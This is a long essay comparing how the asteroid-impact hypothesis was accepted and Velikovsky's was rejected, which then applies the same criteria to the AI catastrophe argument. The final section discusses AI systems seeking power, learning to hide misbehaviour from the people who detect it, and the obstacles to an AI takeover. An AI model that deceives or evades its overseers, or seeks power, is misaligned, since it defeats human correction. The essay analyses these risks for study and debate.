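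A lasting rejection is usually stronger evidence against a claim than an early one. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that specialists at first reject 95% of false revolutionary claims and 50% of true ones. An early rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 95, or about one-half, which is weak evidence against the claim. If after thirty years they still reject 95% of the false claims but only 5% of the true ones, the ratio falls to 1 in 19. The comparison holds only if somebody keeps looking at the evidence. A reader who waits for the specialists' later verdict will often be late to accept a true claim, as someone who trusted the textbooks in 1979 would have been.

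Alexander does not recommend this caution for everything, and he says he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He is also glad that some people never learn this caution. He writes that they are more likely to become Velikovskians, but that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

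## Which feature made the difference

The Alvarez and Velikovsky cases differ in nearly every feature, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. That requires hypotheses that share some of these features and lack others. The most useful are the impact hypotheses that scientists proposed before 1980, because their central idea was much the same as the Alvarez team's.

### Earlier proposals of an impact

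In 1956 the biologist Max de Laubenfels suggested in the *Journal of Paleontology* that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs. T. J. Perkins, a graduate student at the University of Utah, describes the argument in a post on the blog Extinct. De Laubenfels inferred a short burst of intense heat because large, exposed animals had died while birds, mammals and smaller reptiles had survived. Slow cooling should have killed palms and snakes, and slow warming should have driven many species towards the poles, but he saw little sign of either. Plants could have grown back from roots and seeds. He proposed that the heat came from a larger version of the 1908 Tunguska explosion, which by his account had heated nearly a thousand square kilometres of Siberia enough to kill every animal there.

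De Laubenfels was right about the impact, but hardly anyone paid attention. His main evidence was which animals died and which survived, and others had already explained that by disease, climate change and egg-eating mammals. He also gave geologists nothing new to measure.

The palaeontologist Digby McLaren had much more standing. He had studied a sudden extinction in the Late Devonian, more than 300 million years before the dinosaurs died out, when a reef ecosystem vanished around the world. In his 1969 presidential address to the Paleontological Society, he argued that a giant meteorite was the most likely cause. According to the Geological Society of America's account of his career, the idea was controversial, but scepticism waned in the 1980s. McLaren's evidence, however, was that the extinction had been abrupt, and many things can cause an abrupt extinction. Geochemists later found some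 extra iridium near the rock layer that marks the extinction, but attributed it to living things. His hypothesis became more respectable after 1980 without gaining good evidence of its own.

Harold Urey's case is the best evidence that scientific standing was not enough. He had a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he had criticised Velikovsky, so nobody could mistake him for a follower. In 1973 he proposed in *Nature* that comets had ended several geological periods, including the Cretaceous. For some of the later periods, he cited tektites, natural glass thrown out by large impacts, whose ages roughly matched. He had no such trace for the end of the Cretaceous, and most geologists ignored him.

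The closest case in time is that of the astronomers Bill Napier and Victor Clube, who argued in *Nature* in November 1979 that the Solar System picks up comet-like bodies as it travels through the Galaxy, and that some of these hit the Earth and cause catastrophes. In *Catastrophes, expectations, and the evidence*, the biologist Leigh Van Valen worked out who had proposed what and when. *Nature* received Napier and Clube's paper on 7 June 1979. The Alvarez team's first abstract, written for a meeting that May and June, reported the iridium but suggested only a supernova as its source. The team did not propose a source inside the Solar System until September. Napier and Clube were therefore slightly ahead with the idea of impacts, but they had only astronomical arguments, and geologists gave most of the credit to the Alvarez team, which had evidence from the boundary clay.

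### The iridium without the Nobel Prize

Jan Smit had physical evidence but very little scientific standing. In 1979 he reported that several trace elements were unusually abundant at the boundary near Caravaca in Spain, but he had not yet interpreted the result. In May 1980 he and Jan Hertogen published their measurements, including iridium, in *Nature* and argued for an impact. The Alvarez paper appeared about two weeks later.

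Van Valen pointed out that Smit and Hertogen cited one of the Alvarez team's abstracts, so their interpretation may not have been independent, although their measurements were. In the same issue of *Nature*, the geologist Kenneth Hsü argued that a comet had struck and that its cyanide had poisoned the plankton. Few researchers kept the cyanide part of his explanation, but the idea of an impact survived. Van Valen concluded that the origin of the hypothesis "seems somewhat diffuse".

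Geologists accepted Smit's measurements despite his modest reputation. It is harder to tell how fast they would have accepted the impact if he alone had proposed it, because a Nobel laureate made the same claim within weeks.

### A clear test that failed

The Nemesis hypothesis had eminent supporters and a clear test. In 1984 two groups of astronomers and physicists proposed that a dim companion of the Sun caused the apparent 26-million-year cycle of extinctions, which the palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski had just reported. Once in each orbit, the star would disturb the cloud of comets around the Solar System and send some towards the Earth. Richard Muller, a former student of Luis Alvarez, was one of the proposers.

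The length of the cycle determines how far away the star should be. For a small body orbiting the Sun, Kepler's third law gives

a³ = P²,

where P is the period in years and a is the average distance, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun. A period of 26 million years gives an average distance of about 88,000, or 1.4 light years. That is much closer than any known star except the Sun, so even a faint red dwarf would be easy to see, and its apparent position would shift noticeably as the Earth moved.

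Astronomers have since surveyed the whole sky in infrared light and have not found Nemesis. In 2014 Kevin Luhman reported that NASA's WISE satellite had ruled out a planet the size of Jupiter within about 26,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. WISE would have detected a star much farther away, because stars are far brighter than planets. The Nemesis hypothesis violated no law of physics, and its supporters had proposed it in a form that others could test, but it failed because the star does not seem to exist.

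### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move. He had plenty of physical evidence that other people could check. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Yet many geologists, especially Americans, rejected the idea until the 1960s. *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, by the philosopher Carol Cleland (2002), gives the usual explanation, that nobody knew of a mechanism that could push continents sideways.

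The historian Naomi Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls this explanation false. Geologists discussed several mechanisms in the 1920s and 1930s. They knew that the layer beneath the crust could flow, at least vertically, because Scandinavia had been rising since its ice sheet melted. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in this layer, which carry the continents along. Geologists now accept a version of this.

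Oreskes gives three other reasons for the American resistance. Wegener seemed to have started with a theory and then looked for support, but American geologists thought they should weigh several hypotheses. Moving continents also conflicted with the model that American surveyors used, very successfully, to calculate how the crust floats. And drift threatened the practice of reading past climates from fossils, since a continent's fauna might depend on where the continent had been. In 1933 two geologists proposed an alternative, that narrow land bridges had once linked the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for most of these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain.

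Oreskes is right that mechanisms were available, but geologists had not accepted any of them. The forces Wegener himself suggested were far too weak, and nobody could yet show that Holmes's currents existed. New evidence changed this. Rock that rises at a mid-ocean ridge records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and then moves away on both sides. If the sea floor moves at speed v, rock that formed t years ago should lie at a distance

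d = vt

from the ridge. At 3 cm a year, a reversal of the field from a million years ago should appear 30 km away on each side. By 1966 geophysicists had confirmed that the sea floor has matching magnetic stripes of this kind. *Predictive Networks and the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a thesis on the episode, attributes the rapid acceptance of moving continents to such predictive successes.

The mechanism for continental drift had been available for more than thirty years when the magnetic stripes were discovered, and geologists accepted continental drift soon afterwards. A sunken land bridge could explain matching fossils but not matching stripes on either side of a ridge.

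### The cases side by side

| Case | Physical trace | Mechanism | Known physics | Predictions | Standing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener, 1912 | Matching rocks and fossils; later, magnetic stripes | Disputed | Disputed | Passed in the 1960s | Established, but not as a geologist | Accepted after about 50 years |
| Velikovsky, 1950 | None | Unworkable | Conflicts | Mixed | Low | Rejected |
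| De Laubenfels, 1956 | None | Burst of heat | Fits | Untested at the time | Modest | Ignored |
| McLaren, 1969 | Only a sudden break in the fossils | Disrupted air and sea | Fits | Untested at the time | High | Unproven |
| Urey, 1973 | None for the Cretaceous | Comet impact | Fits | Untested at the time | Very high | Mostly ignored |
| Napier and Clube, 1979 | None at the boundary | Bodies from interstellar space | Fits | Untested at the time | Professional astronomers | Overtaken |
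| Smit, 1980 | Iridium | Impact | Fits | Shared with the Alvarez team | Low | Accepted |
| Alvarez team, 1980 | Iridium; later, shocked quartz | Dust and darkness | Fits | Mostly passed | Very high | Impact accepted |
| Nemesis, 1984 | Only a disputed cycle of extinctions | Star disturbs comets | Fits | Failed | High | Mostly abandoned |

The pattern suggests that the physical trace mattered more than the proponents' standing, but it does not explain what was special about the iridium. Philosophers and scientists have given several answers.

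### Gould: the iridium gave scientists something to test

The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Sex, Drugs, Disasters, and the Extinction of Dinosaurs*, compared the asteroid with two other explanations. The first came from an experiment on alligators in the 1940s. A 50-gram alligator warmed by a degree in a minute and a half, while a 13-kilogram one took seven and a half minutes. The researchers calculated that a ten-ton dinosaur would need 86 hours, so a large dinosaur that overheated would also have cooled slowly. One of the researchers, R. B. Cowles, suggested that a warming climate had left male dinosaurs sterile. The second explanation, from the psychiatrist Ronald Siegel, was that dinosaurs had fatally overdosed on drugs in flowering plants.

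Gould objected that testicles and livers do not fossilise, so nobody could test either idea. Siegel's theory also did not explain why plankton, which did not eat flowers, died out at the same time. Cowles's suggestion had led to no further research in 35 years. By November 1984, when Gould revised the essay, the Alvarez hypothesis had led to hundreds of studies and a major conference. He thought the iridium made the difference because it was "the source of testable evidence", without which the asteroid would have been just another entertaining story.

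De Laubenfels's paper supports Gould, since it contained the asteroid without the iridium and prompted almost no research.

However, the amount of research does not distinguish the Alvarez hypothesis from Velikovsky's. If it determined success, Velikovsky would have done far better than Cowles. The magazine *Pensée* devoted ten issues to Velikovsky in the early 1970s, the journal *Kronos* ran from 1975 to 1988, and a British society published its own review. His followers also held symposia, argued about radiocarbon dates and proposed rival chronologies.

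Gould could reply that the two bodies of research were very different. Geochemists with no stake in the impact hypothesis could measure iridium at new sites, and clay without any would have counted against it. Much of the writing in Velikovskian journals reinterpreted old texts or defended Velikovsky's existing claims. But some of his followers looked for real tests, as when Ellenberger turned to the Greenland ice cores.

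That makes Velikovsky's theory testable, which is a bigger problem for Gould's answer. Gould was separating testable science from useless speculation, and by that criterion Velikovsky's theory counts as science. Gould seems to have accepted something like this. In *Drawing a gloriously false inference*, he quotes a colleague who called Velikovsky's theories "gloriously wrong", and he allows that they had "at least a glimmer of empirical plausibility". He wrote that they collapsed because Venus turned out to be an old planet with a stable orbit.

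Gould's essay explains why scientists worked on the asteroid hypothesis and not on the idea that dinosaurs died of drug overdoses. But it does not explain why they accepted the asteroid hypothesis and rejected Velikovsky's claim that Venus was once a comet, since they could test both.

### Cleland's smoking gun

Cleland offers an account of how hypotheses about the distant past gain acceptance. Scientists cannot rerun the distant past in a laboratory, so they propose several explanations for what they find and then look for a "smoking gun". She defines this as a trace that singles out one of the available hypotheses as the best explanation of all the traces found so far. A new rival hypothesis can therefore turn a smoking gun back into ordinary evidence.

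The end-Cretaceous extinction fits Cleland's account well. Before 1980, scientists had many explanations and no good way to choose among them. A disease or a change of climate would not have left iridium all over the world, so scientists narrowed the candidates to volcanoes and impacts, and the shocked quartz then favoured an impact. This did not refute the idea that an epidemic had killed the dinosaurs shortly beforehand. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, observes that scientists stopped discussing the epidemic because there was independent evidence for an impact and none for an epidemic.

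Palaeontologists needed different evidence to accept that the impact had caused the extinction. Peter Ward studied ammonites, extinct coiled-shelled relatives of squid, on the Spanish coast of the Bay of Biscay. The highest one he found lay 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that they had died out much earlier. He later found plenty of them right up to the boundary a short way up the coast in France. Other researchers found that fern spores replaced the pollen of flowering plants, as happens today when ferns spread over ground devastated by an eruption.

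Cleland thinks prediction had little to do with the impact hypothesis's success. The Alvarez team found the iridium by accident while trying to measure how long the clay took to form. She thinks the crater wasn't decisive either, because the iridium and quartz had already convinced most geologists, who would not have been surprised if the crater had never been found. In *Historical geology*, the philosopher Derek Turner (2013) objects that her idea of prediction is too restrictive. Cleland mainly has in mind predictions that follow logically from a hypothesis, and an impact does not logically guarantee iridium at any given site. But a prediction only needs to be much more likely to come true if the hypothesis is true. In that sense, the iridium found in a freshwater swamp was a successful prediction that helped the hypothesis gain acceptance.

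Cleland's most useful idea for judging Velikovsky is that smoking guns exist because one event usually has many separate effects. A baseball that breaks a window scatters dozens of pieces of glass. A detective needs only a few of them, so hiding the event would mean removing every piece.

A large, recent event should therefore be very hard to miss. If it would leave ten independent kinds of trace, and researchers have an even chance of finding each one, the chance of finding none is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Cleland warns that a failed search often means little because time destroys traces. That is a good defence for an impact 66 million years ago, but a poor one for planets that supposedly devastated the whole Earth about 3,000 years ago, because Greenland's annual ice layers from that period are still intact.

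### Forber and Griffith: agreement between independent lines

*Historical Reconstruction* (Forber and Griffith 2011) argues that the smoking gun gets too much credit. Any inference from a layer of rock to an ancient event needs background assumptions, such as how much iridium meteorites contain, and a critic can always attack the weakest one. The best protection is to reach the same result in several ways that rely on different assumptions.

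The size of the asteroid is their main example. The team's estimates from the iridium and the clay both used a figure from Krakatoa, but the crater provided an estimate that did not depend on dust. Experiments and simulations indicate that a crater of this kind is about 20 times as wide as the object that made it, so a crater 180 km wide implies an object about 9 km across, well within the team's range of 10 ± 4 km.

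Forber and Griffith point out that even the iridium was persuasive only because researchers found it at many sites. A stream or a hot spring might concentrate the metal in one place, but could hardly have done so in the nearly forty places where researchers had found it within two years. Finding it at many sites does not rule out a worldwide cause, such as a change in seawater, which could affect all of them at once, so researchers needed other evidence for that.

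Velikovsky's many parallels agreed with one another, but they gave his theory little support because most of them depended on the same two assumptions, that similar stories record the same event and that he could realign their dates. If either assumption is wrong, most of the parallels fail as evidence.

Forber and Griffith also ask how much a conclusion would change if the evidence had been different. Ten times as much iridium at Gubbio would have implied an asteroid about twice as wide. If an African people had no flood legend, Velikovsky attributed the absence to amnesia and kept his conclusion.

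They are more doubtful that the impact caused nearly all the extinctions. Fossils of many species become scarce well below the boundary, but rarity can produce such a gap, as it may have done with the dinosaurs in Montana. Let a be the chance of finding a fossil just below the boundary if the species was still alive. Let q be the chance that it was still alive if the extinctions were gradual. If they were sudden, it must have been alive. Finding no fossil then favours gradual extinction by a ratio of

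(1 − qa) ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose q is 0.5. For dinosaurs, a might be 0.05, which gives a ratio of 1.03, or almost no evidence. For plankton, a might be 0.99, which gives a ratio of about 50. A gap in the plankton would therefore have been strong evidence against a sudden extinction, but at Gubbio the large foraminifera continue up to the clay. Each species that continues to the clay favours a sudden extinction by 1 ÷ q, or 2 to 1. These ratios multiply if the species would have died out independently of each other in a gradual extinction.

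In 2011 Forber and Griffith concluded that the impact had certainly happened and had helped to kill some species, but that the fossils could not show it had killed nearly all of them. They warned against the circular argument of using the impact to date the last dinosaurs and then crediting it with killing them all at once. They also thought ecologists were far from being able to work out from the impact which species should have survived. The model that Ying and colleagues published in 2026 has made a good start on this, but only for plankton.

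### Thagard's explanatory coherence

Different kinds of evidence can agree on a hypothesis that is false. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell believed that no hypothesis had ever explained a kind of fact it was not made for and then turned out to be false. Paul Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, gives phlogiston as a counterexample. Chemists once thought this substance escaped from burning things, and they extended the theory to rusting and breathing, but it was wrong. Forber and Griffith's standard is stricter than Whewell's because they want separate methods to agree on a date or a quantity. The phlogiston theory would have had difficulty meeting that standard, since metals gain weight when they rust.

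Thagard proposes judging a hypothesis by its explanatory coherence, meaning how well it fits with everything else people have reason to believe. A hypothesis gains support from the facts it explains, from deeper hypotheses that explain it, and from similar explanations that work elsewhere. It loses support if it contradicts or competes with other claims, and an explanation that needs many assumptions counts for less. Observations have some credibility of their own. Thagard built these rules into a computer program called ECHO, which represents each claim as a unit in a network. Claims that fit together raise each other's activation, conflicting claims lower it, and the program accepts those that end up with high activation.

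This approach considers several features at once. Velikovsky's comet would explain many legends, but nearly every explanation needs an extra assumption, such as that Athena was Venus. His account of the comet also conflicts with ordinary mechanics, which explains eclipses, tides and the paths of spacecraft. De Laubenfels's meteorite hypothesis contradicted nothing important, but it explained little that rival hypotheses could not.

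The weakness is that someone has to decide what explains or contradicts what before the program can run. *The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (1988), which Thagard wrote with Greg Nowak, found that drift was highly coherent given what Wegener believed and incoherent with much of what his opponents took to be known. A follower of Velikovsky who entered the revised Egyptian dates as facts might well get a favourable result too.

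Thagard acknowledges that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. He has more confidence in a theory when it keeps explaining new evidence and scientists can explain the theory itself at a deeper level, but he does not require the deeper explanation. Doctors had good reason to believe that germs cause disease before anyone knew how a virus takes over a cell. Similarly, geologists accepted the impact while researchers were still revising their explanations of how it caused the extinctions.

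### Had the culture changed?

Perkins also argues that, evidence aside, scientists were more willing to accept a catastrophic explanation in 1980 than in 1956, drawing on the palaeontologist David Fastovsky and the historian David Sepkoski. They had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis and years of worry about nuclear war, so sudden destruction from the sky had become easy to imagine. Some geologists also began to take catastrophes more seriously in the 1960s and 1970s. De Laubenfels suspected that American scientists would have been less dismissive if the Tunguska explosion had happened in the United States.

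This may explain part of the difference between 1956 and 1980, but the other cases limit how much it can explain. McLaren and Urey both wrote after the missile crisis, but Urey's paper had little effect. Culture can hardly have changed much in the seven months between Napier and Clube's paper and the Alvarez team's. Velikovsky was very popular with students in the early 1970s, so the public was open to ideas about catastrophes, but his popularity did not win over astronomers.

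Scientific knowledge had also changed since 1956. Geologists learned to recognise shocked quartz as a sign of impacts only in the 1960s, and astronomers had since discovered many more asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. An impact was therefore more plausible in 1980 for reasons unconnected with nuclear war. The impact theory in turn influenced research on nuclear war. Gould recounts that in April 1982 Luis Alvarez compared the energy of the impact with that of a full nuclear exchange. The theory then helped prompt Sagan and others to calculate whether a nuclear war could darken the sky.

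### What was necessary and what only helped

A trace that rival hypotheses could not easily explain comes closest to being necessary for acceptance. In these cases, no hypothesis won general acceptance without one. Urey had a Nobel Prize and proposed a physically possible impact, but his hypothesis was not accepted. The Alvarez team had the same two advantages and also had the iridium. Matching fossils were not enough for continental drift, because geologists could explain them with land bridges. A hypothesis could still be right without such a trace, as de Laubenfels was about the impact.

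Agreement with known physics was probably also necessary, but the controls are a poor test of this because nearly all of them had it. Cold fusion provides some evidence, since it had an eminent proponent and reported measurements but conflicted with nuclear physics, and most physicists rejected it.

Physical consistency also explains why scientists could revive de Laubenfels's idea but not Velikovsky's. An asteroid impact violated no law of nature, so scientists could consider it when they found the iridium. If geologists had found an unusual layer of dust from 1500 BC, they would have considered a volcano, a small impact or a laboratory error long before a close approach by Venus.

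So the success and the failure have different explanations. The Alvarez hypothesis succeeded mainly because researchers found traces of the impact. Velikovsky's failed because it conflicted with physics and because nobody could find the traces that such a large and recent disaster should have left. If the missing traces had been its only problem, *Worlds in Collision* would have been unsupported but still possible, like de Laubenfels's paper.

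Three features together were enough to establish the impact: its traces excluded the main rival explanations, several fairly independent methods agreed, and nothing about it conflicted with physics. No single feature was sufficient. The iridium alone, for example, did not rule out volcanoes. Even together, they did not establish how much of the extinction the impact had caused.

Geologists accepted the impact even though the Alvarez team was wrong about how long the dust stayed in the air, so a correct and detailed mechanism was not necessary. The team did need some possible way for the impact to have caused the extinctions. Successful predictions mattered more for continental drift than for the impact, and the failed search for Nemesis shows how much a clear prediction can damage a hypothesis when it fails.

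The Alvarez team's scientific standing mostly affected how quickly their hypothesis gained acceptance. It helped them get the attention of people who might have ignored an unknown geologist from the Netherlands. Cold War anxieties may have helped too.

### Few cases, chosen in hindsight

These conclusions rest on very few cases. Five features, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only nine rows. Most of the rows concern impacts or comets, and Smit and the Alvarez team studied the same layer, so there are only two separate successes, the impact hypothesis and continental drift. If half of all serious hypotheses had a good trace, both successes would have one by chance a quarter of the time.

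The selection of cases is also biased. People remember de Laubenfels because the Alvarez team later proved him right about the impact. A hypothesis that had a good trace but failed anyway would be much harder to find, and a few such examples would weaken the argument that traces matter. Hindsight can also distort how the features are judged. Someone who knows that continental drift was accepted is likely to see Holmes's convection currents as a sound mechanism, but in 1935 they looked like a guess.

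A better study would take every explanation of the extinction published in one decade, record the features of each, and only then find out what became of them.

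## The AI catastrophe argument: mechanism, limits and scenarios

The Alvarez team and Velikovsky both made claims about past events, which other people could check by looking for traces of them. The AI catastrophe argument is that advanced AI whose aims differ from ours could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. Such a catastrophe would be in the future and has left no traces to check, so the case depends more heavily on mechanism and physical consistency.

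### The premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets the argument out step by step. It concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith gives six premises, which reduce to five if the first two are combined:

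1. By 2070 people will be able to build such systems and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Systems with safe aims will be much harder to build than systems with unsafe aims that still look good enough to deploy.
3. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and do great damage.
4. People will fail to stop this, and nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power.
5. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

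Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith originally gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are rough and subjective, but they show that he most doubted that safe aims are much harder to achieve and that people would fail to correct the systems that went wrong.

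Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend a similar argument with much more confidence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. They argue that developers train these systems by adjusting billions of numbers until they perform well, rather than designing them in detail, and that nobody can read a system's aims from those numbers. The Alignment Newsletter reports that Soares also expected powerful systems much sooner than Carlsmith did.

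### No known law forbids it

None of these premises conflicts with a known law of nature. The human brain shows that a physical object can plan, do research and persuade people on about 20 watts. Carlsmith's report notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second, and that optical signals travel about a million times as fast as nerve impulses. These ratios make it hard to argue that the brain has reached a physical limit, though they do not measure intelligence. The argument does not require any energy comparable to the 10⁴¹ erg that Jupiter would have needed to eject Venus.

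Consistency with known physics keeps a hypothesis's starting odds from being negligible, but it does not make them high. Urey's comets and the Nemesis hypothesis also fitted known physics, and Nemesis does not seem to exist.

Some versions of the argument are also harder to reconcile with physical limits. For example, an AI could invent a new technology in an afternoon by thought alone only if the work required no slow experiments. Carlsmith warns against assuming that every physically possible kind of competence or foresight will be available. He says a system may need more computing power, more data and a lot of real-world trial and error to improve itself.

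### How close the capabilities are

The evidence that people will build very capable AI is much stronger than it was in 2021. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

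Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) is not the cause.

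Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Nobody can repeat METR's analysis without Anthropic's data, whereas Jan Smit could measure iridium in Spain independently of the Berkeley team.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be getting their work done. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the two growth rates add. If c is the growth from compute and m the growth from better methods, total growth is

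g = c + m.

Suppose each used to supply half of the total. If g doubles while c stays the same, m has to triple. Cotra then assumes that progress on methods depends equally on research labour L and on the computing power K available for experiments, so that

m ∝ √(LK).

Tripling m without extra experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the increase at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times now, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. The result depends heavily on METR's headline figure, however. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps give a little over three times as much labour.

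If better AI speeds up research, and the research produces still better AI, progress could run away or it could fade. Suppose the speed of progress doubles in 12 months and each further doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, all the doublings, including the first, would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40 months, and progress would hit some physical limit before then. If r is 1.2, every doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.)

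A more serious objection to the first premise is that these measurements mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that is harder to check. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

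The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers found faults, the agents added caveats and continued in the same direction. The researchers repeated one test with a different company's model and software, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

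Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written text. Stronger models have also come out since. But their result is compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up researchers a great deal while the researchers supply the judgement. METR itself reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

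Setting Carlsmith's first two probabilities to 100%, as if capability were certain, raises his estimate of catastrophe from 5% to only about 10%. Rapid progress could raise it further by leaving people less time to correct mistakes, but the remaining doubt is about what the systems would aim at and whether anyone could stop them.

### From imperfect aims to seeking power

Developers reward what they can measure during training, and a system may learn something different from what they wanted. One agent learned to open chests with keys. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that such mistakes happen but denies that they lead to catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

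- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents are therefore likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have the wrong aims but would be harmless. The argument works only if an AI's concern for people is so weak that its other goals could outweigh the disempowerment of everyone.

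Mathematical results on power-seeking do not close this gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards are random, there is a three-in-four chance that the best outcome requires staying on. But developers do not choose rewards at random, and staying on falls far short of taking over the world. Thorstad concludes that theorems of this kind fail to establish his third claim.

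He also doubts that we can learn much about language models from the errors of simple game-playing agents, because language models have absorbed much of human moral thinking. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused for the right reasons.

That answer shows that GPT-4o could recognise what people would condemn, but it is weaker evidence about how a more powerful system would act when a goal and a scruple conflict. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to understand people well, which is why he thinks good behaviour in tests may reveal little about their aims. Thorstad's scruples came from evolution and upbringing, whereas an AI's would have to come from the same imperfect training that is in question.

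Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Thorstad's third claim, because only some deployed systems, not a wide range of agents, need to have dangerous aims. If a thousand independently trained systems each had a 0.1% chance of such aims, the chance that at least one had them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The other 999 would oppose a single rogue system, though, so a flaw that many systems share is the greater danger.

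Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how misalignment grows from a key-collecting agent that misses chests to a system indifferent towards humanity. Some systems have already misbehaved in more worrying ways than that agent, but the size of that step is still the least specified part of the mechanism.

### Stopping a system that seeks power

Weak systems would probably misbehave before strong ones did, while people could still shut them down. Carlsmith calls such incidents "warning shots" and thinks they would help, but doubts they would be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that get caught. More capable systems can better predict what people will detect, so incidents might become rarer even if nobody had fixed the aims behind them. Some companies might also deploy a system they knew to be risky, for profit or to keep up with a competitor. Carlsmith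 compares the situation to climate change, which is still getting worse even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

Carlsmith also describes the difficulties an AI would face. It would need money, people or robots to do physical work, and computing power, and the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. It would have to hide all this from governments, banks and its own developer, which might have well-behaved AI systems helping them. He writes that getting from seeking power to holding it is "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

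Obstacles of this kind are central to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They favour many defences against AI risks, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

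The argument from slow institutions is strongest where people have to give permission. A regulator can refuse to approve a drug, but an AI that breaks into a computer network does not need anyone to adopt it. Other delays apply to every agent, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build. Together, these bottlenecks would slow a takeover, but less than they slow a new medicine. Companies could also remove some of them by giving AI systems access to their money, code and machines.

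### Looking for the asteroid's mass

The Alvarez team could calculate the asteroid's mass and energy from a measured amount of iridium, and later researchers could correct the figures the team had guessed badly.

The AI catastrophe argument has good measurements only for its early steps. Developers know how much compute they use and can track how capability rises with it. But no formula predicts a system's power over people from its capability score, and nobody knows what score on METR's index would mean people could no longer correct a system. The outcome also depends on the defences in place at the time, unlike the damage from an asteroid.

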